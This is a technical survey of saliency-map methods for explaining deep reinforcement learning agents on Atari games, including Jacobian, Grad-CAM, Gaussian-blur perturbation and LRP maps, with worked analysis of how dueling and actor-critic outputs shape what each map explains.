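# Saliency maps for Atari agents: gradient, perturbation, relevance-propagation, object-level and action-specific methods

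## What an Atari agent outputs and what a saliency map can explain

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel, patch or object in an input picture by its influence on a chosen output of a neural network. Such maps began in computer vision, where researchers wanted to explain image classifiers (*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). If a network labels a photograph "ship", the map might mark the sails. In deep reinforcement learning, the picture is often a frame of a video game, and the network is an agent that learns by trial and error which moves bring the most points. Atari 2600 games, run in an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment, are a common test bed.

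A game-playing network can produce several outputs for the same frame, such as an estimate of how well the game is going and a preference for the next move. A saliency map describes how one of these, called the map's explained output, depends on the input. Two correct maps of the same agent and frame can therefore differ because they explain different outputs.

### The input

The Atari console draws frames of 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, 60 times a second. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) judged that processing these raw frames would take too much computation. They converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square around the playing area. A single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving, so they stacked the last four frames into one input of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.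 The agent also skips frames, repeating its last action during the skipped ones. If it looks at every fourth frame, the stack spans about a fifth of a second of play.

A recurrent network handles movement differently, by carrying information from one step to the next. The agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) received one grey 80 by 80 frame at a time and used a layer of 256 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, placed after the image-processing layers, to carry this information.

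When an agent's input is a stack of four frames, every screen position has four scores, one per frame, and researchers have to merge them or show only one. When the agent uses a recurrent network, a map of the current frame omits whatever the agent carries over in memory. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of an agent that uses earlier frames to work out a ball's velocity.

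Both designs start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record where each filter's pattern occurs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the dimensions of the standard Atari network. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time (a step of 4), the second has 64 filters of 4 by 4 with a step of 2, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3 with a step of 1. These layers reduce the 84 by 84 image to a grid of 20 by 20, then 9 by 9, then 7 by 7. Each cell of the last grid still corresponds to a specific patch of the screen, 36 pixels wide. A fully connected layer of 512 units then mixes all the cells, and after that nobody can tell from the numbers alone where on the screen they came from. Saliency methods try to recover that link. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses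 the same layers.

### Q, V, advantage and the softmax

Reinforcement learning measures success by the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Greydanus and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a point scored a hundred steps later counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now.

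Three quantities follow from the return, and Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define them as most of the field does. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The state value, V(s), is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage is the difference between the two:

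$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the state's overall value. A network outputs estimates of these quantities, and a saliency map explains those estimates, which may be wrong.

Some agents use the softmax function to output a probability for each action. The network first computes a logit for each action, which can be any real number. The softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

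A hypothetical agent has three moves with Q-values of 3, 2 and 1, which it uses as its logits. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2.

| Move | Q-value | Softmax probability | Advantage, softmax policy | Advantage, greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 0.665 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Stay | 2 | 0.245 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Right | 1 | 0.090 | −1.58 | −2 |

Under the softmax policy, V is 0.665 × 3 + 0.245 × 2 + 0.090 × 1, or about 2.58. A greedy policy always takes the best move, so V is the largest Q-value, 3, and the best move has an advantage of zero.

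If all three Q-values rise by 10, as might happen in a state that is better whatever the agent does next, V also rises by 10, but the softmax probabilities, the advantages and the choice of move stay the same. This change would show up in full in a map of the Q-value for "left" but not at all in a map of the probability of "left".

### Two designs, two sets of outputs

An actor-critic network has separate outputs for the policy and the state value. For the A3C algorithm (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2016) typically use a convolutional network with one softmax output for the policy, one linear output for the state value, and all other layers shared. The policy output, or policy head, is the actor. The value head is the critic, and its estimate is the baseline used during training to measure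 whether an action turned out better than expected. For a game with n actions, the agents of Greydanus and colleagues have n + 1 final units, n for the action logits and one for the state value V.

When a network has separate policy and value heads, a researcher can choose which head to explain or draw a map for each. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) still does this, taking separate gradients of the value and of the log-probability of an action for agents that play the game *Starpilot*. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts explanations by whether they concern an agent's whole policy, a sequence of its interactions or a single action. A map of the policy head for one frame fits the single-action category well enough, but a map of the value head is an awkward fit because it explains an estimate rather than an action.

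A deep Q-network, or DQN, has no separate heads. Its last layer has one unit per action, each unit gives a Q-value, and apart from occasional random moves during exploration the agent takes the action with the largest one. The formula for the advantage, turned round, shows what each of these units contains:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

Every Q-value includes the same state value V(s). If blurring part of the frame changes Q(s, a), the change is the sum of the changes in V(s) and in the advantage A(s, a). The derivative of Q with respect to a pixel splits the same way. Under a greedy policy, the chosen action's Q-value equals the state value, at least by definition. A raw saliency map of that Q-value shows what makes the state look good or bad to the agent, which may have little to do with why the agent chose that action.

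Wang and colleagues report that in *Seaquest*, after training with Double DQN (a variant of the DQN algorithm that reduces overestimated values), the average state value was about 15, some 375 times the average gap of roughly 0.04 between the best and second-best actions. They cite these figures to show that a little noise in the updates can reorder the actions, but the imbalance also directly affects what a saliency map can explain.

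Suppose that blurring one region of a *Seaquest* frame lowers every Q-value by 0.15, one per cent of the average value. The ranking of the actions does not change, so the agent makes the same move. Suppose that blurring a different region instead lowers only the best action's Q-value, by 0.05. If that action led the second-best by 0.04, the agent now chooses the second-best. A map that scores regions by the change in the raw Q-value would still give the first region three times the score of the second.

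The ratio of 375 should be interpreted with care, because perturbations and gradients measure changes. A constant V of 15 would not affect the map, which depends on how strongly V varies with the picture. The *Seaquest* averages do not measure that variation directly, but evidence from *Pac-Man* suggests that it can be large. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, observed Q-values of around 1 in some states of that game and around 50 in others. They also remark that people who apply saliency maps to such agents often ignore the double meaning of the outputs, and their benchmark measures value and advantage separately.

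*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as explaining a function's output, whereas gradient methods explain its local variation. LRP's pixel scores must add up to the output, so the size of the Q-value matters. If the chosen action has a Q-value of 15 and the runner-up 14.96, LRP distributes 15 units over the frame, even though the two actions differ by only 0.04.

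### Five choices behind every map

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) presents a general framework for methods that explain a model by removing features from its input. These methods differ in three independent choices: how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse and how they summarise each feature's influence. Five choices describe saliency maps for Atari agents better, because gradients and LRP don't remove features and the maps also differ in their units and display.

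1. Which output does the map explain? The candidates include V, the Q-value or advantage of the chosen action, its softmax probability, and the whole vector of logits. For a DQN this choice decides how much of the state value ends up in the map.

2. How does the method probe the network? It can change the input and run the network again, or it can send a signal backwards from the output to the pixels. Changing the input requires no access to the network's insides, but the change has to put something in place of what it takes away. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a plain grey square brings in colour and edges of its own, to which the network may respond. Backward methods avoid this, at the price of needing the weights and, in the case of LRP, a rule for dividing the signal at each layer.

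3. What is the unit? It may be a single pixel, a patch or a whole object such as a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man*. A backward pass gives scores for all pixels at once. A perturbation method needs a fresh run of the network for every unit it tests, and an 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixel positions, so in practice such methods tend to use larger units. Objects are the easiest to read, but they require a program that recognises them first.

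4. Which formula turns the response into a score? A signed difference preserves direction: it separates an object that raises the agent's estimate from one that lowers it. An absolute value throws the direction away. So does a square, which also exaggerates contrast, since a response twice as large gets four times the score.

5. How does the map reach the screen? Somebody has to scale the scores, enlarge a coarse grid to the size of the frame and pick a colour. This sounds like housekeeping, but if every map is stretched to its own maximum, a frame in which nothing matters much looks as vivid as one in which a single object decides the move. A threshold changes the impression again: *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* keeps only the places where the normalised score exceeds 0.1 and shows them as a black-and-white mask.

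Published methods usually vary in more than one of these respects, so it is hard to tell which choice makes two maps of the same frame differ.

Five methods cover most of the range of saliency maps for Atari agents. Jacobian saliency, which Wang and colleagues apply to a dueling network (a Q-network with separate streams for V and for the advantages), takes the absolute derivative of one stream's output with respect to each input pixel. The blur saliency of Greydanus and colleagues blurs one small region at a time and scores the region by the squared change in the logits or in V. LRP, which Lapuschkin and colleagues use on Atari Q-networks, passes an output value back through the layers, dividing all of it among the pixels. Object saliency, from Iyer, Li and colleagues' *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), paints over a recognised object with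 the background colour and records the signed change in the chosen action's Q-value. SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) propose in *Explain Your Move*, applies a softmax to the Q-values and measures how much a perturbation lowers the chosen action's share. It combines that fall with a factor that shrinks when the perturbation also changes the other actions' shares relative to one another.

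## Jacobian saliency on dueling networks

Jacobian saliency scores pixels by their derivatives, an idea from work on image classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reason from a linear model, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = wᵀI + b. In such a model the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives at I₀:

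$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel is bright in the map if a small change in its brightness in the input frame would change the score a lot. Backpropagation, which also computes the derivatives used in training, produces the whole map in a single pass.

A saliency map of a Q-value mixes the state value with the advantage. Wang and colleagues' dueling network outputs the two separately, and they drew a map for each.

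### Two streams and one Q-value

A dueling network uses the convolutional layers of the standard Atari network, then splits into two streams of fully connected layers, each with a hidden layer of 512 units. The value stream outputs a single number, V̂(s). The advantage stream outputs a number Â(s,a) for each of the game's actions, which range from 3 to 18 across Atari games. The last step combines the streams into Q-values, so any algorithm that trains a Q-network can also train a dueling network.

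Wang and colleagues designed the dueling network for states where the choice of action hardly matters. In *Enduro*, a racing game, steering left or right matters only when a collision is near, but the agent always needs a good estimate of the state value. A training update in an ordinary Q-network adjusts the estimate for only one action, whereas every update in a dueling network also adjusts the value stream, which all actions share. The dueling network scored higher than a single-stream network of about the same size in 43 of 57 games.

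The obvious way to combine the streams is to add them. But then one could add 5 to V̂ and subtract 5 from every Â without changing any Q-value, so training on Q-values cannot settle how much belongs to which stream. Wang and colleagues call this sum unidentifiable and report that it also performs poorly. They subtract the average advantage instead:

$$Q(s,a) = \hat V(s) + \Big(\hat A(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} \hat A(s,a')\Big)$$

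Here n is the number of actions. They also considered subtracting the largest advantage, which would make V̂ equal to the Q-value of the best action, but preferred the average because it made training more stable.

### The *Enduro* maps

For the value stream, Wang and colleagues compute the absolute gradient of V̂ with respect to the input frames. For the advantage stream, they pick the action with the largest advantage output, which is also the greedy choice, and compute the absolute gradient of that one output:

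$$\left|\nabla_s \hat V(s)\right| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|\nabla_s \hat A(s,a^*)\right|,\quad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \hat A(s,a')$$

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" puts the saliency map in the red channel of a colour image and the grey game frame in the green and blue channels. Large derivatives look red on dark parts of the frame but white on white objects, where small derivatives look cyan. The colour therefore depends on the frame as well as on the map.

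In *Enduro*, the value map highlights the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map highlights little when the road ahead is clear, but it highlights a car immediately in front. This fits the definitions of value and advantage, since a distant car affects how the race will go, while a car on a collision course affects which way to steer. However, the paper shows only two time steps from one game, with a link to videos, and doesn't report how often the pattern holds.

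Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the same contrast in two other games. In *Breakout*, their advantage map was slightly stronger on the agent's paddle, and their value map was stronger at the top of the wall, where a ball that breaks through scores many points. In *Seaquest*, the advantage map was stronger on the submarine and the value map was stronger on the oxygen bar, though both maps were very noisy. Here too, the researchers judged single frames by eye.

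*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* comes closer to a measurement, using actor-critic agents for *Starpilot*. The value masks covered large parts of the scene at every image resolution. The policy masks became sparser at higher resolutions with the Impoola network but stayed diffuse with Impala. Whether the map for the choice of action is tight apparently depends on the network as well as on which output is being explained.

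### What each stream's gradient describes

The names of the streams suggest that V̂ is the state value and Â the advantage. The combining equation gives them somewhat different meanings. Wang and colleagues do not work out what this does to their maps, but it follows in a few lines of algebra. Averaging both sides of the equation over the n actions makes the bracket vanish, which leaves

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

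The value stream therefore outputs the plain average of the Q-values, which includes actions the agent would never take. For the hypothetical agent with Q-values of 3, 2 and 1, V̂ is 2, whereas the state value under a greedy policy is 3. Wang and colleagues describe the two outputs as "off-target by a constant", but the gap between the best Q-value and the average changes from state to state, so the gradients differ as well. Suppose a car in *Enduro*, which has nine actions, lowers the Q-values of three actions by 3 and leaves the other six, including the best, unchanged. V̂ then falls by 1, and the value map highlights the car even though it affects only actions the agent won't take.

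The advantage output is looser still. Let c(s) be any function of the state, and add it to Â(s,a) for every action. The average advantage rises by c(s) too, the two cancel, and no Q-value changes. Two networks could therefore agree on every Q-value in every state, play identically, and still have different advantage maps, because

$$\nabla_s\big[\hat A(s,a) + c(s)\big] = \nabla_s \hat A(s,a) + \nabla_s c(s)$$

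The last term never affects the policy. Subtracting the mean before differentiating removes it:

$$\nabla_s\Big[\hat A(s,a^*) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'}\hat A(s,a')\Big] = \nabla_s Q(s,a^*) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'}\nabla_s Q(s,a')$$

The right-hand side contains only Q-values, so c(s) cannot enter it. The correction can reverse the order of two pixels, as these invented derivatives of the advantage outputs show for an agent that chooses "left":

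| Pixel | Left | Stay | Right | Mean | Left minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| On a nearby car | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The score pixel is 4.5 times as bright as the car pixel in the raw map but half as bright in the corrected map.

It is unclear how large the unwanted part is in trained agents. The nearly empty advantage map for the clear road suggests that it was small in that frame, unless the image's scaling hid it. But nothing in training pushes it towards zero. Because the network subtracts the mean, the error corrections that reach the advantage outputs always add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the final layer's weights, averaged over the actions, would therefore keep their random starting value, and the shared part of the advantages would be a random mixture of whatever features the stream had learned. Optimisers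 that rescale each weight's step separately break this exact balance, but that is no reason to expect the shared part to vanish.

The corrected maps don't require a dueling network. Any DQN has Q-values, so a researcher can differentiate their average for one map and the chosen Q-value minus the average for the other. In an actor-critic network, the gradient of an action's log-probability already includes a similar subtraction. With z for the logits and π for the action probabilities,

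$$\nabla_s \log \pi(a\mid s) = \nabla_s z_a - \sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,\nabla_s z_b$$

so anything that shifts all the logits equally drops out. The mean here gives more weight to likely actions. Subtracting the maximum, the alternative that Wang and colleagues set aside, would not help with the chosen action, since its corrected advantage would be zero in every state and its map blank.

### What a derivative leaves out

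Even a derivative of the right output can miss things the agent depends on. Most of the network's hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative, and the backward rule set out by Simonyan and colleagues passes no gradient through a unit in that state. For example, a unit might be active only when the water around the submarine is empty, so that a nearby shark switches it off. Dimming the shark slightly would leave the unit off, so the derivative through it is zero, but removing the shark would switch the unit on and change the Q-value.

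Taking the absolute value of each derivative discards its sign, which may carry evidence about movement. Rosynski and colleagues kept the signs in a dueling agent's *Breakout* maps and found positive gradients at the ball's earlier position and negative ones around its current position. This pattern might reflect sensitivity to the ball's direction, but taking absolute values reduces it to two similar marks.

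Greydanus and colleagues object that moving an image along its gradient tends to take it away from realistic images. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes the console as having 128 bytes of working memory, or 1,024 bits. A single 84 by 84 grey frame takes 56,448 bits at eight bits per pixel, so the game can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible frames. Objects in a game move, appear and vanish, but a pixel derivative measures the effect of making one pixel slightly lighter or darker, which rarely happens in play. Greydanus and colleagues suspect that their blur gives more readable maps because it approximates a derivative in one meaningful direction.

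Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a program that passes gradients from the pixels back to the memory. In principle, a researcher could connect an agent to it and measure how a Q-value depends on the byte that stores the ball's position, instead of on the ball's pixels. But their own study looks at gradients between the joystick and the screen. These are surrogate gradients from a smoothed version of the console, because the real one works in whole bits and has no useful derivatives.

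### Gradient maps as evidence about DQN agents

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) drew Jacobian maps over game frames to try to diagnose faults in ordinary DQN agents. *Breakout* has two screens of bricks worth 448 points each, but the best agents of the time scored only about 450. The second screen differs from the first only in the score shown. Zahavy and colleagues found gradients on the score digits in several games and suggested that agents over-fit to the score and then fail to generalise to the new screen.

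The maps support the claim that the score affects the value estimate, which agrees with the *Enduro* value map, but they don't establish that the score causes the failure on the second screen. Zahavy and colleagues proposed testing this by training an agent that cannot see the score.

Zahavy and colleagues' *Seaquest* example is weaker evidence. The player should rescue divers and shoot sharks. In one frame the map highlights a diver and the agent shoots at it, while in another the map does not highlight the diver. They conclude that the agent sometimes mistakes divers for enemies. The gradient shows only that the diver influences the output. The rest of the conclusion depends on watching the agent shoot and on a separate finding that value estimates were no higher in states with an available diver.

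Two years later, Greydanus and colleagues criticized the "generally poor quality of Jacobian saliency" and showed a side-by-side comparison with their own method for an actor-critic agent. They found the maps hard for people to read, but granted that the derivative takes little computation and has a clear mathematical meaning. Rosynski and colleagues defend gradient methods in general, but they thought the plain gradient was a poor debugging tool because it mixed important features with too much noise across their agents and games.

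They also had to multiply the gradients of their A3C agents' policy outputs by 250 to make them visible. One possible cause is the softmax. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 1/250 when p is 0.996, so the map for a nearly certain choice is almost black. Differentiating the logits instead of the probabilities avoids this.

### Smoothed, integrated and guided gradients

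Several variants try to make gradients less noisy or less local. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) summarises it. Integrated gradients address saturation by adding up derivatives along a straight path from a baseline image u to the actual image x. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) gives the score of pixel i as

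$$IG_i = (x_i - u_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(u + \alpha(x-u)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to f(x) − f(u), the change in the output from the baseline u to the frame x. If the baseline is a black frame, the derivatives also cover points on the path where a unit that is inactive at x was still active. But Atari frames have large black areas, and any pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of zero, whatever its role. The partly brightened frames along the path also cannot occur in the game.

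Saulières lists studies that use both variants on reinforcement learning agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses plain gradients and SmoothGrad to cross-check its mainly LRP-based results for four training algorithms on four Atari games. It sums the saliency of each object's pixels and averages over a fixed set of 50 inputs. Since the inputs stay the same throughout training, a change in an object's total must come from the network's weights, whereas a single map might reflect the object's size or sharp edges.

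That second possibility is the main objection to guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Rosynski and colleagues found it the clearest and most stable method for all their agents, and it helped them find bugs. One recurrent dueling agent scored over 3,000 points despite programming errors, so its score did not reveal them. Maps of its two streams showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream, which the researchers traced to a wrongly linked layer and a mistake in merging the streams.

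*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) reported that guided backpropagation on image classifiers behaves like an edge detector, producing much the same map when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. Rosynski and colleagues argue that this does not apply to reinforcement learning, because their maps differed between well and badly trained agents. However, they did not repeat the randomisation test. Differences between two agents show that the weights affect the map, but do not show how much of it just outlines objects.

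### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on a convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied it to A3C agents. For each feature map Lᵏ, the grid that one filter produces, they average the gradient of the action's logit hᵃ over all Z cells. They then add up the feature maps with these averages as weights:

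$$\alpha_k^a = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial h^a}{\partial L^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map}^a = \text{ELU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^a L^k\Big)$$

The exponential linear unit (ELU) keeps positive values and compresses negative ones, whereas the original method sets negative values to zero. The resulting coarse heat map is enlarged to the size of the frame.

In *Pong*, the saliency maps followed the ball for an agent trained for 500,000 frames, but often didn't highlight it for an agent trained for at least 40 million. The longer-trained agent repeated the same winning shot each round, then retreated to a corner, and it won by the full 21 points. In *BeamRider*, the map highlighted the three remaining torpedoes even when the agent chose an action that could not fire them. Weitkamp and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent had not learned to use them properly.

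They also examined a *Seaquest* agent that died from lack of oxygen. Its maps did not directly highlight the oxygen bar, so they suggest that the agent had never connected the bar with the end of the game. The agent's behaviour is consistent with that, but the missing highlight is poor evidence, because Rosynski and colleagues found that Grad-CAM failed to show the oxygen bar in *Seaquest* where guided backpropagation did.

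Both groups also obtained maps that highlighted nearly everything except the important objects. Weitkamp and colleagues show a *Pong* map that covers the field but leaves out the ball, and wonder whether it still reflects some pattern the agent uses. Rosynski and colleagues call such maps inverted and saw them more often in deeper layers and with less well-trained agents. The averaging step may be responsible, because a ball occupies only one or two cells of a grid, so the background can determine the size and even the sign of a filter's average gradient.

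Grad-CAM did have one practical use early in training. A modified version that Rosynski and colleagues call G1Grad-CAM already highlighted the fish and the submarine in *Seaquest* after 325 episodes, when the agent was still choosing three quarters of its moves at random. The rewards showed no learning until about episode 1,500. A comparison with an untrained network would have shown how much of the highlighting was due to training.

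Rosynski and colleagues had hoped that Grad-CAM, which computes a separate map for each action, would highlight the fish that the agent was about to avoid or attack. It did not do so for any agent, and they suggest that averaging over the feature maps blurred the differences between actions. In the dueling agents, the value stream may also have contributed. If the explained output is a full Q-value, every action's map contains the same gradient of V̂, so the maps for different actions will look alike where that gradient is large.

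## Gaussian-blur perturbation saliency for actor-critic agents

Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the frame, run the network again and measure how much its outputs change. The blur is a larger change to the input than the infinitesimal one used in a derivative. They designed the method for agents with separate policy and value heads, and draw one map for the actor and one for the critic.

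### Blurring one patch

The method starts with a blurred copy A(I) of the current frame I. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights fall off with distance along a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. A mask M(i,j) then mixes the copy into the original around one location (i,j):

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I) \odot M(i,j)$$

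The symbol ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask is also a bell curve, with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). If the mask equals 1 at its centre, the blurred copy makes up 100 per cent of the image there, 61 per cent five pixels away, 14 per cent at ten pixels and 1 per cent at fifteen. The patch fades out gradually, so it has no border for the network to respond to.

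Greydanus and colleagues describe the blur as adding spatial uncertainty, so that when it covers the ball in *Pong*, the policy has less information about where the ball is. The blur nearly deletes small objects. A bright spot of two pixels on a plain background keeps about 3 per cent of its contrast, while a strip two pixels wide and eight tall, about the size of a *Pong* paddle in the shrunken frame, keeps about 21 per cent.

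Blurring has no effect inside a large area of uniform colour, because it averages identical pixels. If an agent in a racing game used the colour of the sky to tell the time of day, a blur-based saliency map could show this only along the sky's edges.

### Two scores and 256 passes

For each blurred frame, the network outputs a new vector of action logits z′ and a new value estimate V′. The two scores compare these with the outputs for the original frame:

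$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac12 \lVert z - z' \rVert^2 = \tfrac12 \sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2, \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac12 (V - V')^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues chose logits over softmax probabilities because the maps came out sharper.

Scoring every pixel of an 80 by 80 frame would take 6,400 runs of the network. "Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" reports that testing every fifth pixel in each direction is good enough, which takes 256 runs on a 16 by 16 grid, plus one for the original frame. Neighbouring masks overlap, so no object is missed between test locations, but two objects a few pixels apart, such as a ball about to hit a paddle, share a highlight.

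Making saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes, the amount that Greydanus and colleagues studied, takes about 1.5 million runs of the network. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) proposes building an attention module into the network instead, so that the agent produces a map as it plays. This requires training a new agent, whereas the blur method can be used on any existing agent that can be run.

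The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the game screen and adds it to one colour channel, usually blue for the actor and red for the critic. In a notebook that compares blur maps with Jacobian maps, Greydanus and colleagues set the strength of each overlay by hand with a parameter named "fudge factor" in the code. It is 200 for the actor's blur map and 100 for the critic's, compared with 1 and 15 for the two Jacobian maps. A region may therefore look more blue than red even if it matters no more to the actor than to the critic.

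The notebook also weakens the comparison with gradients. Its Jacobian map for the actor does not show the gradient of the chosen action's logit. The code multiplies each logit's gradient by the logit itself, adds up the results and squares the sum at each pixel x:

$$\Big(\sum_a z_a \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x}\Big)^2$$

Adding 5 to every logit in every state would not change the agent's policy, but it would change this map. The actor's Jacobian map may be poor partly because of this choice of output to explain.

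Greydanus (2017) published the code and trained agents, so others can repeat the procedure. The developers of xaitk-saliency, an open-source software library, did so for *Breakout* in *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They set the blur's standard deviation to 3, whereas Greydanus and colleagues called 3 the variance in a 2017 workshop paper. A variance of 3 would give a much weaker blur.

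### What the squared scores mix together

The actor score can be high for a region that has no effect on the policy. The softmax ignores any constant c added to all the logits, because the factor e^c cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_a + c}}{\sum_b e^{z_b + c}} = \frac{e^c e^{z_a}}{e^c \sum_b e^{z_b}} = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The squared difference does not ignore it. Suppose a blur changes the logit of action a by δₐ. Each change is the sum of the average change over all n actions, δ̄, and a remainder dₐ. The remainders add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish when the changes are squared and summed:

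$$S_\pi = \tfrac12\sum_a (\bar\delta + d_a)^2 = \tfrac{n}{2}\,\bar\delta^2 + \tfrac12\sum_a d_a^2$$

Only the second term has anything to do with the policy. The hypothetical agent with logits of 3, 2 and 1 for left, stay and right shows how misleading the first can be:

| Blurred region | Logits after the blur | Probability of left | Actor score | Second term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67 | – | – |
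| A | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0 |
| B | 2.2, 2.8, 1 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Region A scores more than twice as high as region B, although only blurring B changes the agent's preferred move. Subtracting the average change before squaring would fix this without running the network again.

Greydanus and colleagues do not report how large the first term is in their agents, and there is little reason to expect training to keep it small. The policy log-probability's updates to the logits sum to zero, as they do for a dueling network's advantages, so they do not directly correct the part that all logits share. The actor and critic heads also receive the same LSTM units as input. A feature that matters only for the value estimate could therefore move all the logits together and appear in the actor map.

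The second term also has a weakness, which is that it gives every action the same weight. The *Breakout* agent can do nothing, fire, move right or move left, and firing has no effect once the ball is in play. If a blur then makes the agent prefer firing to doing nothing, the saliency score rises even though the game continues as before. SARFA starts from this objection. Huber and colleagues later found that the saliency score depends only weakly on the network's output layer.

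Squaring also hides whether a region helped or hurt. If V is 5, and blurring an enemy raises it to 6 while blurring a target lowers it to 4, both regions score 0.5 and appear in the same shade of red. For the critic, a map of V − V′ would keep the sign without extra runs of the network. For the actor, a researcher would first have to pick an action, since a vector of changes has no single sign.

### *Pong* and the agent's memory

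The *Pong* agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps, in which very little besides the agent's own paddle was salient as the ball approached, and only the ball was salient after the kill shot. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits the game's determinism, and had overfit to this one opponent. They do not discuss the actor and critic maps separately for this game.

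The ball may also be missing from the saliency map because the method blurs only the current frame, while the LSTM keeps the memory it built up from earlier, sharp frames. For every blurred copy, xaitk-saliency's code gives the network the stored memory from the previous step. That memory can hold the ball's last position and velocity. Since the ball flies in a straight line between bounces, blurring it for one frame removes hardly any information. An agent that tracked the ball closely and could beat any opponent might therefore produce the same map.

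Greydanus and colleagues come close to this explanation when they write that the ball needs "minimal frame-wise attention". But the ball's straight flight is predictable against every opponent, so low saliency on the ball is no evidence of overfitting to one of them. In the workshop paper, they wrote more cautiously that the agent attends to little besides its paddle "probably because" the other movements are deterministic, but they dropped "probably" in the 2018 paper. Determinism also doesn't explain the second map, where only the ball is highlighted after the kill shot, even though it is just as predictable then.

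Greydanus et al. ran one experiment on memory. They shrank the LSTM's cell state, the vector that carries information between steps, by 1 per cent instead of blurring the frame, and measured how much the policy changed. In *Pong* and *Breakout* the change was largest just before the ball hit the paddle, while the pattern in *Space Invaders* was less clear. The *Pong* and *Breakout* results are consistent with an agent that uses its memory of the ball to time its return, but they point out that the policy might be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

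A better test would also blur the ball in the last ten frames and recompute the LSTM's memory from the blurred frames. An agent that follows a fixed routine should still return the ball, but one that tracks the ball from memory should start to miss.

### Aiming and tunnelling

In *Space Invaders*, the actor and critic maps differ in ways that fit their roles. The agent appeared to be aiming, but it might have been firing into dense groups of aliens. The actor map highlighted a particular alien while the critic map still highlighted one that the agent had just destroyed. Once the agent fired, the critic map highlighted the new target too, which Greydanus and colleagues interpret as anticipation of the reward. Both maps often covered the area above the ship, which may show the agent whether it has a clear shot or is safe from enemy fire.

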